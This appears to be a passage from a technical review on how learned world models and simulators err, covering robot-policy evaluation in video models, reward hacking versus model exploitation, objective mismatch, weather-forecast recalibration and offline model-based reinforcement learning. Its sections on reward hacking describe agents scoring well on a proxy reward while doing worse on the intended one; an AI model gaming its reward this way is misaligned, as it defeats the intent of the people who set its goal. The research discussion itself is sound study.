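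Zhao and colleagues warn that these models may make policies look better than they are, but they didn't test this directly. The original Cosmos3 Nano often left objects near their starting positions. This error would make a policy look better than it is if the real robot knocks over a bottle, and worse if it lifts the bottle.

### Predicting how a policy fails

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets policies act inside video models, choosing each action from the latest generated image. It compares the results with runs in two physics simulators (5,000 in RoboTwin and 1,500 in LIBERO) and 400 runs on a real humanoid robot, the G1. Experts labelled each failure by its type and the stage of the task where it happened.

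The benchmark tests seven video models on RoboTwin, using 20 tasks and five policies. For the best model, DW05, predicted and actual success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 across the five policies. The other six models' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Repeating the runs in RoboTwin itself gave 0.94, so chance doesn't explain the low figures. No model had a correlation above 0.10 for the stage at which policies fail. DW05 might therefore help an engineer choose a policy, but not decide which part of it to repair.

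In another test, researchers looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. The researchers picked pairs with large changes, which makes this figure less striking, because a model that gave the same prediction for both scenes in each pair would have understated every change.

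DreamDojo underestimated grasp failures in one task and overestimated them in another, so the benchmark doesn't support a general rule that video models are optimistic. In a RoboTwin task with blocks of different sizes, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of runs. DreamDojo predicted only 6% and placed most of the failures at a later stage, which is consistent with a bias toward successful grasps. But in a LIBERO task, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18–36% of runs, and DreamDojo predicted 98–100%. Expecting optimism because robot data contain few failures would therefore have predicted the direction of the error correctly only for the block.

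### A simulator that underrated its robots

The most encouraging results come from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on recordings of robots. The fine-tuned model takes a first image and a sequence of planned robot poses, and generates what four cameras would see. The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second episode succeeded. Including later tests, the study used more than 1,600 real-world trials.

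The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low overall.

Choromanski and colleagues score rankings by their mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the policies that the simulator places in the wrong order relative to it and take the largest real difference in success among those pairs. They then average these values over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. In the earlier example with predictions of 70%, 75% and 45%, the first two policies are in the wrong order and their real success rates differ by 0.2. The three values are therefore 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which gives a score of 0.13.

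They also changed the scenes with an image editor and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. The simulator predicted that extra toys on the table would reduce the best policy's success the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The real results largely matched the predictions, with a violation score of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, although the predicted success rates were again too low. The ranking of policies was harder to check for unfamiliar objects because every policy did badly on them.

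The study links the low predictions to the simulator's known weaknesses in modeling contact, especially with small objects. In one example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Such errors are more likely to make a successful attempt fail than to make a failed one succeed.

### Which way the gap points

A simple calculation combines these results. Let $p$ be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the simulator turns a share $h$ of real failures into successes, and a share $a$ of real successes into failures. The predicted success rate and the reality gap are then

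$$\hat{p} = (1-a)p + h(1-p), \qquad \hat{p} - p = h(1-p) - ap$$

The gap is positive if $p$ is below $h/(h+a)$ and negative if it is above. With $h = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, the crossover is at 67%. A policy that really succeeds 30% of the time succeeds 41% of the time in simulation, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time succeeds 83% of the time in simulation. The same simulator therefore overestimates the weak policy and underestimates the strong one. It also shrinks the difference between them from 60 points to 42, but preserves their order.

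The line fitted in DreamTrue corresponds to an $h$ of about 0.09 and an $a$ of about zero, so nearly all of the baseline's net error came from failures that it showed as successes. In the Veo simulator, successes shown as failures must have outnumbered failures shown as successes. If $h$ and $a$ differ between policies or scenes, the ranking can change too, as it did for the rotated bottle.

A simulator should be expected to overestimate the real-world performance of policies trained in it, unless its settings are much stricter than reality, because training favours behaviour that fails in the real world but succeeds in the simulator. If a policy was trained elsewhere, the simulator is likely to overestimate its performance when the policy fails often and the simulator was trained on few examples of failure, and to underestimate it when the policy is already good but faults in the simulated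 images disrupt it.

A pessimistic simulator isn't necessarily safer to rely on. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model less optimistic by labelling every altered action in its training data as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but the value it predicted for successful actions was only 0.10 higher than for failing ones, compared with 0.28 for a version trained on the true outcomes.

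## Telling a wrong model from a wrong goal

When a robot does the wrong thing, it may have mispredicted the results of its actions, or it may have predicted them correctly while maximising the wrong reward. Better training data can fix the mispredictions but not the wrong reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the attic is upstairs, the other two rooms are downstairs, and the battery lasts for one floor. The owner values all the rooms equally, so the robot should clean downstairs. The robot could have a wrong model, such as a map with the two floors swapped, or a wrong goal, such as a reward that counts only the attic.

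| Map | Reward | What the robot cleans | After correcting only the map | After correcting only the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Bedroom and kitchen | No change | No change |
| Wrong | Right | Attic | Bedroom and kitchen | Attic |
| Right | Wrong | Attic | Attic | Bedroom and kitchen |
| Wrong | Wrong | Bedroom and kitchen | Attic | Attic |

Suppose a robot is meant to clean the downstairs rooms but cleans the attic instead. A wrong map or a wrong reward could each cause this, so watching the robot doesn't reveal which one is at fault. If only one is wrong, correcting the map settles the question, because the robot will then go downstairs only if the map was the problem. When both are wrong, the faults can cancel. A robot rewarded for cleaning the attic, with a map that puts the attic downstairs, cleans the right rooms by luck, and correcting either fault alone makes it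 do worse. Other pairs of faults don't cancel, and a robot with those may keep failing until an engineer corrects both.

### Accurate models that control badly

Engineers usually train a world model to predict, then use it to make decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these aims in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, in which a simulated animal runs. For each model, they compared the probability it gave to recorded next states with the reward a planner earned using it.

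Models that predicted recordings of expert runs more accurately tended to achieve higher reward, with many exceptions, but there was no clear trend for accuracy on recordings that covered the full range of states. This makes sense, because a controller that keeps the pole upright never needs accurate predictions of how a fallen pole moves.

Lambert and colleagues then deliberately damaged a good cartpole model. They used a search procedure to adjust its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the planner's reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score on recorded data improved slightly. The planned actions looked much the same before and after, except at one moment when a small change had a large effect. Ordinary training isn't designed to find such models, so the experiment shows only that a model with a good prediction score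 can still lead to low reward.

They also tried giving more weight to training data close to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Using only data very close to it made control worse, because the model had little information about how to recover from a slip.

The problem has persisted beyond these small models. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes prediction error on held-out data as the usual basis for training and choosing latent world models.

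*VPFlow* (2026) compared training a model to predict its own next latent state with training it to predict value, the return expected from a state onward. Planning was worse when state-prediction error was lower. In one task, the encoder trained on state prediction produced latent states that were trivially easy to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. The comparison is somewhat biased against state prediction, because other designs include safeguards against this collapse and the one in *VPFlow* does not.

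Objective mismatch is a problem with the model, like the wrong maps in the cleaning example. The cartpole planner had the right reward throughout, and only its model got worse.

### What a model can safely leave out

If a planner uses a model only to compute values, the model can drop anything that doesn't affect them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Many planners compute values by repeating the Bellman update, which replaces the value of a state with the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

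$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the model supplies the next state $s'$, and $v$ holds the current values. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pair of policy and value function from those sets.

Suppose the cleaning robot now works only downstairs. At each step it can clean the room it is in, which earns 1, or drive to the other room, which earns nothing. Its model is so lossy that it gives each room a 50% chance of being the robot's next location, whatever the robot does.

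With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 10 in either room. The true dynamics and the lossy model therefore both give 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for cleaning now and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for driving first. The robot cleans, which is optimal, even though its model predicts its location no better than chance.

Now suppose the kitchen is dirtier, so that cleaning it earns 3 per step. For a robot in the bedroom, driving to the kitchen and cleaning there is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and staying is worth 10. But in the lossy model, driving doesn't make the robot any more likely to be in the kitchen, so it wastes a step. The model gives a value of 19 for cleaning now and 18 for driving, so the robot stays in the bedroom.

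The model hasn't changed, so whether a lossy model counts as wrong depends on the reward. Anyone who knew that the model had lost the robot's location could have predicted this failure as soon as the kitchen carried a higher reward than the bedroom.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as more policies and value functions are added, until only the true model is left. In the two-room example, a single value function that differs between the rooms is enough if the policies try both actions in both rooms. Richens and colleagues prove a related result, that an agent competent at many long tasks can't be badly wrong about common events.

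Ordinary training may also miss an available value-equivalent model. If a model is too small to represent everything, the version that best fits the recorded transitions can get values wrong that another version of the same size would get exactly right. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments on two grid games and cartpole, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to fit transitions, especially when they were small. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence also underlies MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

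### Turning a model error into a reward error

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in reward while doing worse on the intended one. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The earlier definition of model exploitation has the same form, with two models in place of two rewards.

In their version of the house, the robot can clean any set of rooms, and each room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that leaves out the kitchen is safe because it never ranks a set of rooms above one the owner likes more. A reward that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. A reward that values all three rooms equally is also safe if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the last room is worth 3, the robot will wrongly prefer cleaning the other two. Roughly, a reward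 can omit details if all of them together matter no more than any single detail it includes.

A reward that can be hacked won't always be hacked, and the same is true of a model that can be exploited. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which optimising hand-built stand-in rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. For example, the two-room robot starts in the bedroom and earns a reward of 3 for cleaning the kitchen. The lossy model ranks the robot's two policies in the wrong order. Moving to the kitchen is worth 27 in reality but 13.5 in the model, while staying in the bedroom is worth 10 in reality but 19 in the model.

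The proof uses a count of how often each policy takes each action in reality, with later steps discounted. It defines a new reward for each action as the worse policy's count minus the better policy's.

| | Clean the bedroom | Drive to the kitchen | Clean the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for staying | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Count for moving | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| New reward per step | +10 | −1 | −9 |

A policy's return is its counts multiplied by the rewards and added up. Under the new reward, staying earns 10 × 10 = 100 and moving earns −1 − 81 = −82. In general, if $F^{\pi}$ lists the better policy's counts and $F^{\pi'}$ the worse one's, the worse policy wins by

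$$\|F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi}\|^2$$

which is 182 here. It is always positive, because two policies with different real returns must have different counts.

So a robot with a perfect model and this strange reward stays in the bedroom, just as the robot with the lossy model and the right reward does. We could tell them apart by starting both in the kitchen, where the robot with the lossy model would clean and the one with the strange reward would drive to the bedroom. The construction matches only one reversed pair of policies, and a designer is unlikely to write such a reward by accident.

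A wrong model can't always reproduce the mistakes of a wrong goal. Suppose the owner wants the robot to run in quiet mode at every step, but the reward is higher for running at full power. The intended and actual rewards both depend only on the robot's choice of mode. Errors in its model therefore don't change any policy's return, so they can't reproduce this mistake. Rewards are more flexible than models because a reward can assign any number to any action, while a model's probabilities must add up to one.

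This difference also means that a guarantee from Skalse and colleagues no longer holds. They show that when a designer chooses from a finite list of policies, any reward has a safe stand-in that loses some preferences but reverses none. The designer can find one by shifting the reward gradually toward its opposite and stopping as soon as two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every pair ties at the same moment and the stand-in ranks nothing.

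Models have no such guarantee. In the earlier three-policy example, every possible model ranks the policies correctly, with no ties. This makes exploitation impossible, but it also leaves no model with an imperfect ranking to serve as the stand-in.

Outside the mathematics, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the goal was wrong. *AI Finds A Way* distinguishes agents that satisfy a badly written reward from agents that use bugs in their training environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. In the molecule searches, each learned score was both a model of a chemical property and the reward for the search.

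### Replacing predictions with real outcomes

Planners usually rate a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to the goal state in latent space. This distance is a proxy for the real goal, so a bad plan can rate well either because the model mispredicted its outcome or because the correctly predicted outcome is close to the goal state but doesn't achieve the real goal.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated model errors from goal errors on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They executed plans made with the world model DINO-WM and computed each plan's cost twice, once from the frame the model predicted and once from the frame the simulator reached. With the simulator's frames, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one 94% of the time. With predicted frames, the figure was 54%, about the same as chance, so the fault lay in the model rather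 than the cost.

Among plans for the same task, the cost ordered 98% of pairs correctly with real frames but only 25% with predicted ones. The optimizer's curse would explain a result below the 50% expected by chance.

This test scores finished plans, so it shows that the cost function can distinguish successful plans from failed ones. A full search with the true dynamics would provide stronger evidence. The result also applies only to short tasks. In the standard version of the benchmark, the goal is 100 steps away, farther than any plan the planner evaluates can reach, so even perfect predictions might not show which plan makes progress.

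Jia and colleagues also found failures that came from the search rather than from the model or the cost function. They checked 20 failures of the standard planner on the block-pushing task PushT. In 17 of them, a known solution scored better on the cost function than all 900 recorded candidates, so the search had missed better-scoring plans. They then showed that damaging only the model could change why the planner failed, by storing DINO-WM's predictor at lower numerical precision. The share of failures in which a bad plan outscored the known solution rose from 22% to 80% at six bits and 100% at three.

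Engineers can make a similar comparison inside a network. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* applied the same probe to two kinds of latent state in a driving model. The probe scored 0.85 (chance is 0.5) on states computed from real observations, but its score on imagined states fell to 0.71 over 15 steps. Since the probe was the same, the information must have been lost in the prediction step. Disagreement within an ensemble of models gave no useful warning of the loss.

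The success rate can't replace such tests. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) report that planning succeeded in 91% of episodes on the PointMaze task, yet the candidate with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search and frequent replanning helped make up for the poor scores.

### Keeping the model and replacing the cost

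The navigation task TwoRoom gave the opposite result. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM on 100 episodes with distant goals, half of them on the other side of the wall. Planning by latent distance succeeded 7.0% of the time. They then froze the model and trained a small network to estimate how many time steps separate two states in recorded trajectories. When the planner minimized this estimate instead of latent distance, success rose to 96.7%. When they trained the network on shuffled labels, the success rate was zero.

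The model had represented the agent's position, and a linear formula could recover it almost perfectly from the latent state. But the parts of the latent state that carry position accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance, so they barely affected the original cost. Li and colleagues attribute a failure to the cost only if the latent state contains the necessary information, the cost ranks plans badly, and changing the cost alone improves control.

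The new cost function has foreseeable weaknesses of its own. Success was 0% when the recordings lacked coverage of the doorway and rose to 100% with balanced coverage. The cost function also did poorly with wall orientations that were absent from training.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar fault in its own reproduction of the model. Latent distance stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could look like progress. A learned cost function worked with this reproduction, but with the original developers' model it succeeded only 34.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a simpler linear cost function. The learned function had been trained on real frames, and the original model's predicted states drifted too far from them. Correcting the goal thus exposed an error in the model, much as correcting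 one of the cleaning robot's two faults exposed the other.

Results on TwoRoom can also depend on which trained copy of the model researchers use. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether goals behind the wall are harder than equally distant goals in the same room. The test found a large effect, which disappeared with another copy of the model.

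A wrong model and a wrong goal are more difficult to tell apart in a harder version of the task. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026), Vesessook and Yang tested planners that look many steps ahead but carry out only the first few before replanning. The usual planning objective scores the state at the end of the full plan, which the agent never reaches. Scoring the state at the end of the steps the agent carries out repaired planning on PushT and the ordinary TwoRoom task.

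That repair wasn't enough for a deceptive version called Far Door. Even with help from learned values, the agent succeeded 26.5% of the time using the best cost function that gave each plan a single score. Giving the agent waypoints and a local controller to reach them raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Vesessook and Yang conclude that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable.

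In this case, the owner's goal was right, and the representation was good enough for the agent to reach it. The likely fault is in how the planner turned a distant goal into a score for short plans, which makes this a wrong goal in a narrow sense. But waypoints also change how the agent moves, and retrieving the nearest recorded example was a strong alternative, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring function. Li and colleagues' learned scoring function also gave each plan a single score and did well on their version of TwoRoom, so the result doesn't show that all such functions must fail.

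Running the Far Door planner with the true dynamics and its original cost would be a cleaner test. If the agent still headed for the wall instead of the door, better predictions could not have prevented the error.

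## Whether known errors can be corrected

If an engineer knows which way a model will be wrong, she can presumably adjust for it, so a predictable error shouldn't last long in a model that people depend on. Some errors were easy to fix in this way. One extra data point corrected most of the softening in a molecular simulator, for instance. But the argument has four premises, and each can fail:

1. Someone notices the error.
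2. Its cause stays the same while the correction is in use.
3. A correction exists.
4. The correction doesn't create another error that is just as bad.

Whether people notice an error depends on what they measure. FourCastNet did well on ordinary weather after training without strong cyclones, so its usual scores did not reveal the problem. The choice of score can also hide an error. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, using the same reference data for all four. The table shows how many records each model forecast for every 100 that occurred in 2022.

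| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 95 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 48 | 27 |
| Aurora | 38 | 45 | 15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 10 | 18 |

About 65% of HRES's forecasts of record heat were false alarms. HRES generally did best when scored only on the records that occurred, which leaves out false alarms. On a score that includes them, it did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times, although that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Checking the forecasts only after heatwaves would therefore not reveal that HRES predicts record heat too often.

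A correction can also stop working when conditions change. A record-keeper can cancel the garden program's lag by adding 25 centimetres to every prediction, but once the children throw twice as fast, that removes only half the lag. An insider who knows about the slow shutter can instead add the distance the ball travels in a fortieth of a second, which corrects the lag at any speed.

### Recalibrating a forecast

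Weather services routinely correct their forecasts by comparing past forecasts with what happened, which is called recalibration. One common method takes the average $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of an ensemble and replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

$$\mu = a + b\,m, \qquad \sigma^2 = c + d\,s^2$$

The numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ come from past forecasts. Suppose that when the ensemble averaged 20, 25 and 30 degrees, the actual temperature averaged 21, 27 and 33. The line through these points is $\mu = -3 + 1.2m$. Suppose also that the outcomes varied twice as widely around this line as the ensemble's runs varied around their average, so $c = 0$ and $d = 4$.

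The ensemble forecast for tomorrow has a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, and the local record is 34. The uncorrected ensemble implies about a 1 in 30,000 chance of a new record. The recalibrated forecast, with a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 2, implies a 31% chance.

Wessel and colleagues fitted a version of this method, with extra terms for the season, to 2018 and 2019 forecasts from ECMWF's physics ensemble, then applied the correction to forecasts from 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the correction improved the overall temperature score by 14%, while switching to WeatherNext 2 improved it by 25%.

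The correction turned an underprediction of record heat into an overprediction. For every 100 heat records that occurred, the original ensemble's probabilities implied about 68, the recalibrated ensemble's about 139, and WeatherNext 2's about 103. The correction was still worth making, because the recalibrated forecasts scored 14% better than the originals at predicting whether a record would occur.

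Wessel and colleagues suggest that the bell curve gives too much probability to extreme heat. Changes to the physics model may also have contributed. Biegert, Allen and colleagues note in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) that ECMWF typically updates HRES once or twice a year. Forecasters can adapt to such changes by refitting the correction on only the most recent days. Kocsis and Baran explain in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) that a short fitting period lets the correction adapt quickly, for instance to a new season, but may contain too few forecasts for a stable fit.

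Kocsis and Baran also compared wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics and AI ensembles at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics ensemble was substantially better before recalibration. Afterwards the gap was much smaller and was significant mostly at short lead times. Much of the AI ensemble's disadvantage was therefore correctable, at least for ordinary winds.

### What recalibration cannot add

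Statisticians can split a forecast's average score, where lower is better, into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}$$

Recalibration can remove miscalibration, which is the error from assigning the wrong probabilities to different situations, but it can't add discrimination, which is how well the forecasts distinguish those situations. If a video model shows a box falling whether its centre of mass is inside or past the edge, recalibration can change the forecast from a certain fall to a 50% chance of one, but the forecast will still be the same for boxes that fall and boxes that don't.

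For weather records, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues found that all four models had similar discrimination, with Pangu-Weather's the lowest, and that most of the differences between them came from miscalibration. After Biegert, Allen and colleagues recalibrated single forecasts from 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they considered. A GraphCast forecast that stays below the old record can therefore still help predict whether the record will be broken.

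But they fitted this correction to the same 2020 data they tested it on. That is reasonable for measuring how much information a forecast contains, but a forecaster can't do it in advance. Their method gives each forecast a distribution built from past outcomes, and a higher forecast must never get a lower distribution. In a simplified version with one outcome per forecast, suppose forecasts of 20, 21 and 22 degrees preceded temperatures of 23, 21 and 26. The first two outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and the corrected forecasts become 22, 22 and 26.

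Such a method can only predict outcomes that occurred in the data used to fit it. When Biegert, Allen and colleagues fitted it to data from 2018 and 2019 instead of the test data, it gave every new record a probability of zero, whatever the original forecast. The two models in this test, HRES and Pangu-Weather, therefore got identical scores on records. For the most extreme 1% of past values, the models mostly kept the same ranking, but the scores for air pressure one day ahead were about six times worse than when the method was fitted to the test data.

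The bell curve avoids this problem because it extends beyond past outcomes, but its shape there is an assumption. In the temperature example, the correction adds 1 degree to a forecast of 20 and 3 degrees to a forecast of 30. Extending the same line to a forecast of 38 gives a corrected forecast of 42.6, but if the error stops growing at 3 degrees, the corrected forecast should be 41. A forecaster with no past forecasts above 30 can't tell which is right.

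Correcting a model toward either ERA5 or the HRES analysis can also make it look worse against the other, because the two datasets often differ on which events were records. When Wessel and colleagues scored the AI models fine-tuned on HRES analyses against ERA5, the models lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas.

### Keeping a planner away from its model's errors

Correcting a bias in a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but when an engineer corrects a planner's world model, the planner searches again and may find a different error to exploit. Most remedies for planners therefore try to keep the planner from relying on predictions that are likely to be wrong, rather than correct particular errors.

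The basic methods date from 2019 and 2020. Many of them use an ensemble of world models trained on the same recordings from different random starting points. The models' predictions should be similar where recordings are plentiful, but they usually differ where there are too few recordings to constrain them. The standard deviation of the predictions can serve as a measure of the disagreement $U(s,a)$ about action $a$ in state $s$.

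MBPO, a method that Janner and colleagues published in 2019, also keeps rollouts short. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train an ensemble of world models on real experience.
2. Pick a state at random from that experience.
3. From there, roll out the current policy for a few steps in the ensemble.
4. Improve the policy using a mixture of real and generated steps.
5. Return to step 2, retraining the models whenever new real data arrive.

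Errors compound little over a few steps. Because the rollouts start from real states throughout the recordings, training can also cover late stages of a task without a long rollout to reach them.

MOPO, published in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat{r}$ wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,U(s,a)$$

λ sets how cautious the planner is. MOReL, also from 2020, instead ends the rollout with a very low reward at any step where the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

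Suppose the garden robot's model predicts a return of 6 for crossing the lawn and 8 for going behind the shed. The total disagreement is 0.5 for the lawn plan and 3 for the shed plan. With λ = 1, the penalised returns are 5.5 and 5, so the robot crosses the lawn. With λ = 0.5, they are 5.75 and 6.5, so it goes behind the shed. The choice switches at λ = 0.8, and the engineer can't determine from the model's predictions whether λ should be above or below that value.

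### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement between models only detects errors that differ between them. The five versions of the garden program placed the ball between 20 and 30 centimetres too far back. Their predictions had a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres, so anyone relying on disagreement would have expected errors of roughly that size. Adding more versions would give a more precise estimate of this spread but would not reveal the shared error of about 25 centimetres.

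Models trained on the same data often share errors, as when the AI weather models failed on the same records. Even models with different designs can make the same mistake. For example, three molecular simulators predicted the same false ridges. An ensemble trained on the faulty Wall labels would probably have given the same wrong distances.

The planner's search makes this worse because the planner maximises the penalised return, which is still a prediction. Suppose the model overrates each of 1,000 equally good plans by 5, and the penalty subtracts 5 on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The planner chooses the plan with the smallest penalty, and the robot carries it out. By the earlier calculation, that plan's penalised return is still about 3.2 too high.

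### What caution costs

A penalty can also rule out the best plan. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions differed about ten times as much for the other machine, so a large enough penalty stops the agent from ever trying it.

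Over 100 turns, the cautious agent wins about 50 times. Another agent spends ten turns on the unknown machine and then settles on whichever machine is better. This agent wins about 90 times if the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 times if it pays out 10% of the time. Trying the unknown machine risks few wins here because the agent can switch back. It would be a worse idea if one bad turn could destroy the robot.

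Ni and colleagues built a method called NEUBAY on this idea. It trains a policy across an ensemble of 100 models with no penalty, and the policy has a memory of past events so that it can adapt in the real environment. They tested it on simulated robots that learn from fixed recordings, then added penalties of different strengths. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
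|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL recordings | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL recordings | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Moving through mazes | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had chosen the other settings to suit it. Penalties also helped a lot on some tasks. For example, a penalty raised the score on one set of recordings of a hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8. The best existing cautious methods had higher averages than NEUBAY on all four groups of tasks, although NEUBAY set new best scores on 7 of the 33 sets of recordings. NEUBAY did relatively well on poor-quality recordings, which makes sense because copying those closely is a bad strategy.

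Ni and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, chose each method's settings by testing policies in the true environment. An engineer with only recordings couldn't choose λ that way.

### The edge of reach

Short rollouts can introduce errors even if the world model is perfect. The Bellman update depends on the value of the next state, so when a rollout stops after a few steps, the learning procedure has to use its current estimate of the last state's value, which may be wrong.

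Suppose every recording shows the robot at the garden gate, each step moves it at most one metre, and rollouts last three steps. The robot can then reach the three-metre mark only at the end of a rollout. The procedure uses the estimated value of that mark to update the value of the two-metre mark, but it never updates the estimate itself, because no rollout continues from three metres. If the estimate happens to start at 50 and there are no rewards anywhere, then with γ = 0.9 the two-metre mark gets a value of 45, the one-metre mark 40.5 and the gate about 36. The robot therefore heads for the three-metre mark, even though it earns no reward there.

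Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, discovered this by replacing learned world models with the true dynamics. The score of MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, fell on eight of nine sets of recordings, and by more than 80% on five of them, even though the predictions were now perfect. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty was zero. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalty had mainly been keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states, which tend to be far from the recordings, rather than protecting it from model errors as its designers intended.

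RAVL trains an ensemble of value estimates and uses the lowest. The estimates disagree most at states whose values are never updated, so taking the lowest mostly affects those states. The table shows results on recordings of moderately good behaviour.

| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
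| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Model exploitation can't explain these failures. Without a penalty, the estimated values grew so large that only rewards of around 100 million could justify them, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. In a small test environment, Sims and colleagues solved the problem completely by replacing the value estimates at edge-of-reach states with the correct values, which affected only 0.4% of the states used in training.

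Longer rollouts are another solution. With γ = 0.99, the estimate at the end of a rollout keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 0.7% after 500. Ni and colleagues let each rollout continue until the ensemble's disagreement exceeded the highest level in the recordings, and rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps. When they lowered the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recordings, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks dropped from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were far too high. But long rollouts give model errors more time to compound, which was the original reason for shortening them.

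### Whether repeated correction converges

A planner that can act in the real world and learn from the results can correct its overestimates, but it may never correct an underestimate, because it avoids plans it rates poorly. Suppose three plans really earn 5, 6 and 7, and the model predicts 9, 8 and 4. The planner tries the first plan, earns 5 and corrects the prediction. It then tries the second and earns 6. The predictions are now 5, 6 and 4, so it keeps choosing the second plan and never discovers that the third earns 7.

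If the list of plans is fixed and each plan's results don't vary, the ratings always stop changing eventually. Each overrated plan that reaches the top gets corrected, but an underrated plan may never be tried. Someone who knows only this much can predict that the remaining errors will mostly be ratings that are too low. Penalizing uncertainty makes this worse, while rewarding it helps. For example, adding a bonus of 4 to the untried plan's rating would raise it to 8, and the planner would try it.

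Real planners choose among a huge number of possible plans, so how quickly errors are corrected depends on how much the model learns from each failure. If it learns from one crash that there is a fence, it can correct every plan that goes through the fence, but if it learns only that one route failed, the planner may try a slightly different route. Corrections can also have mixed results. The round-trip check helped planners on the Wall task but made some of them worse on PushT, and off-attractor supervision made turbulence rollouts last much longer without making them accurate.

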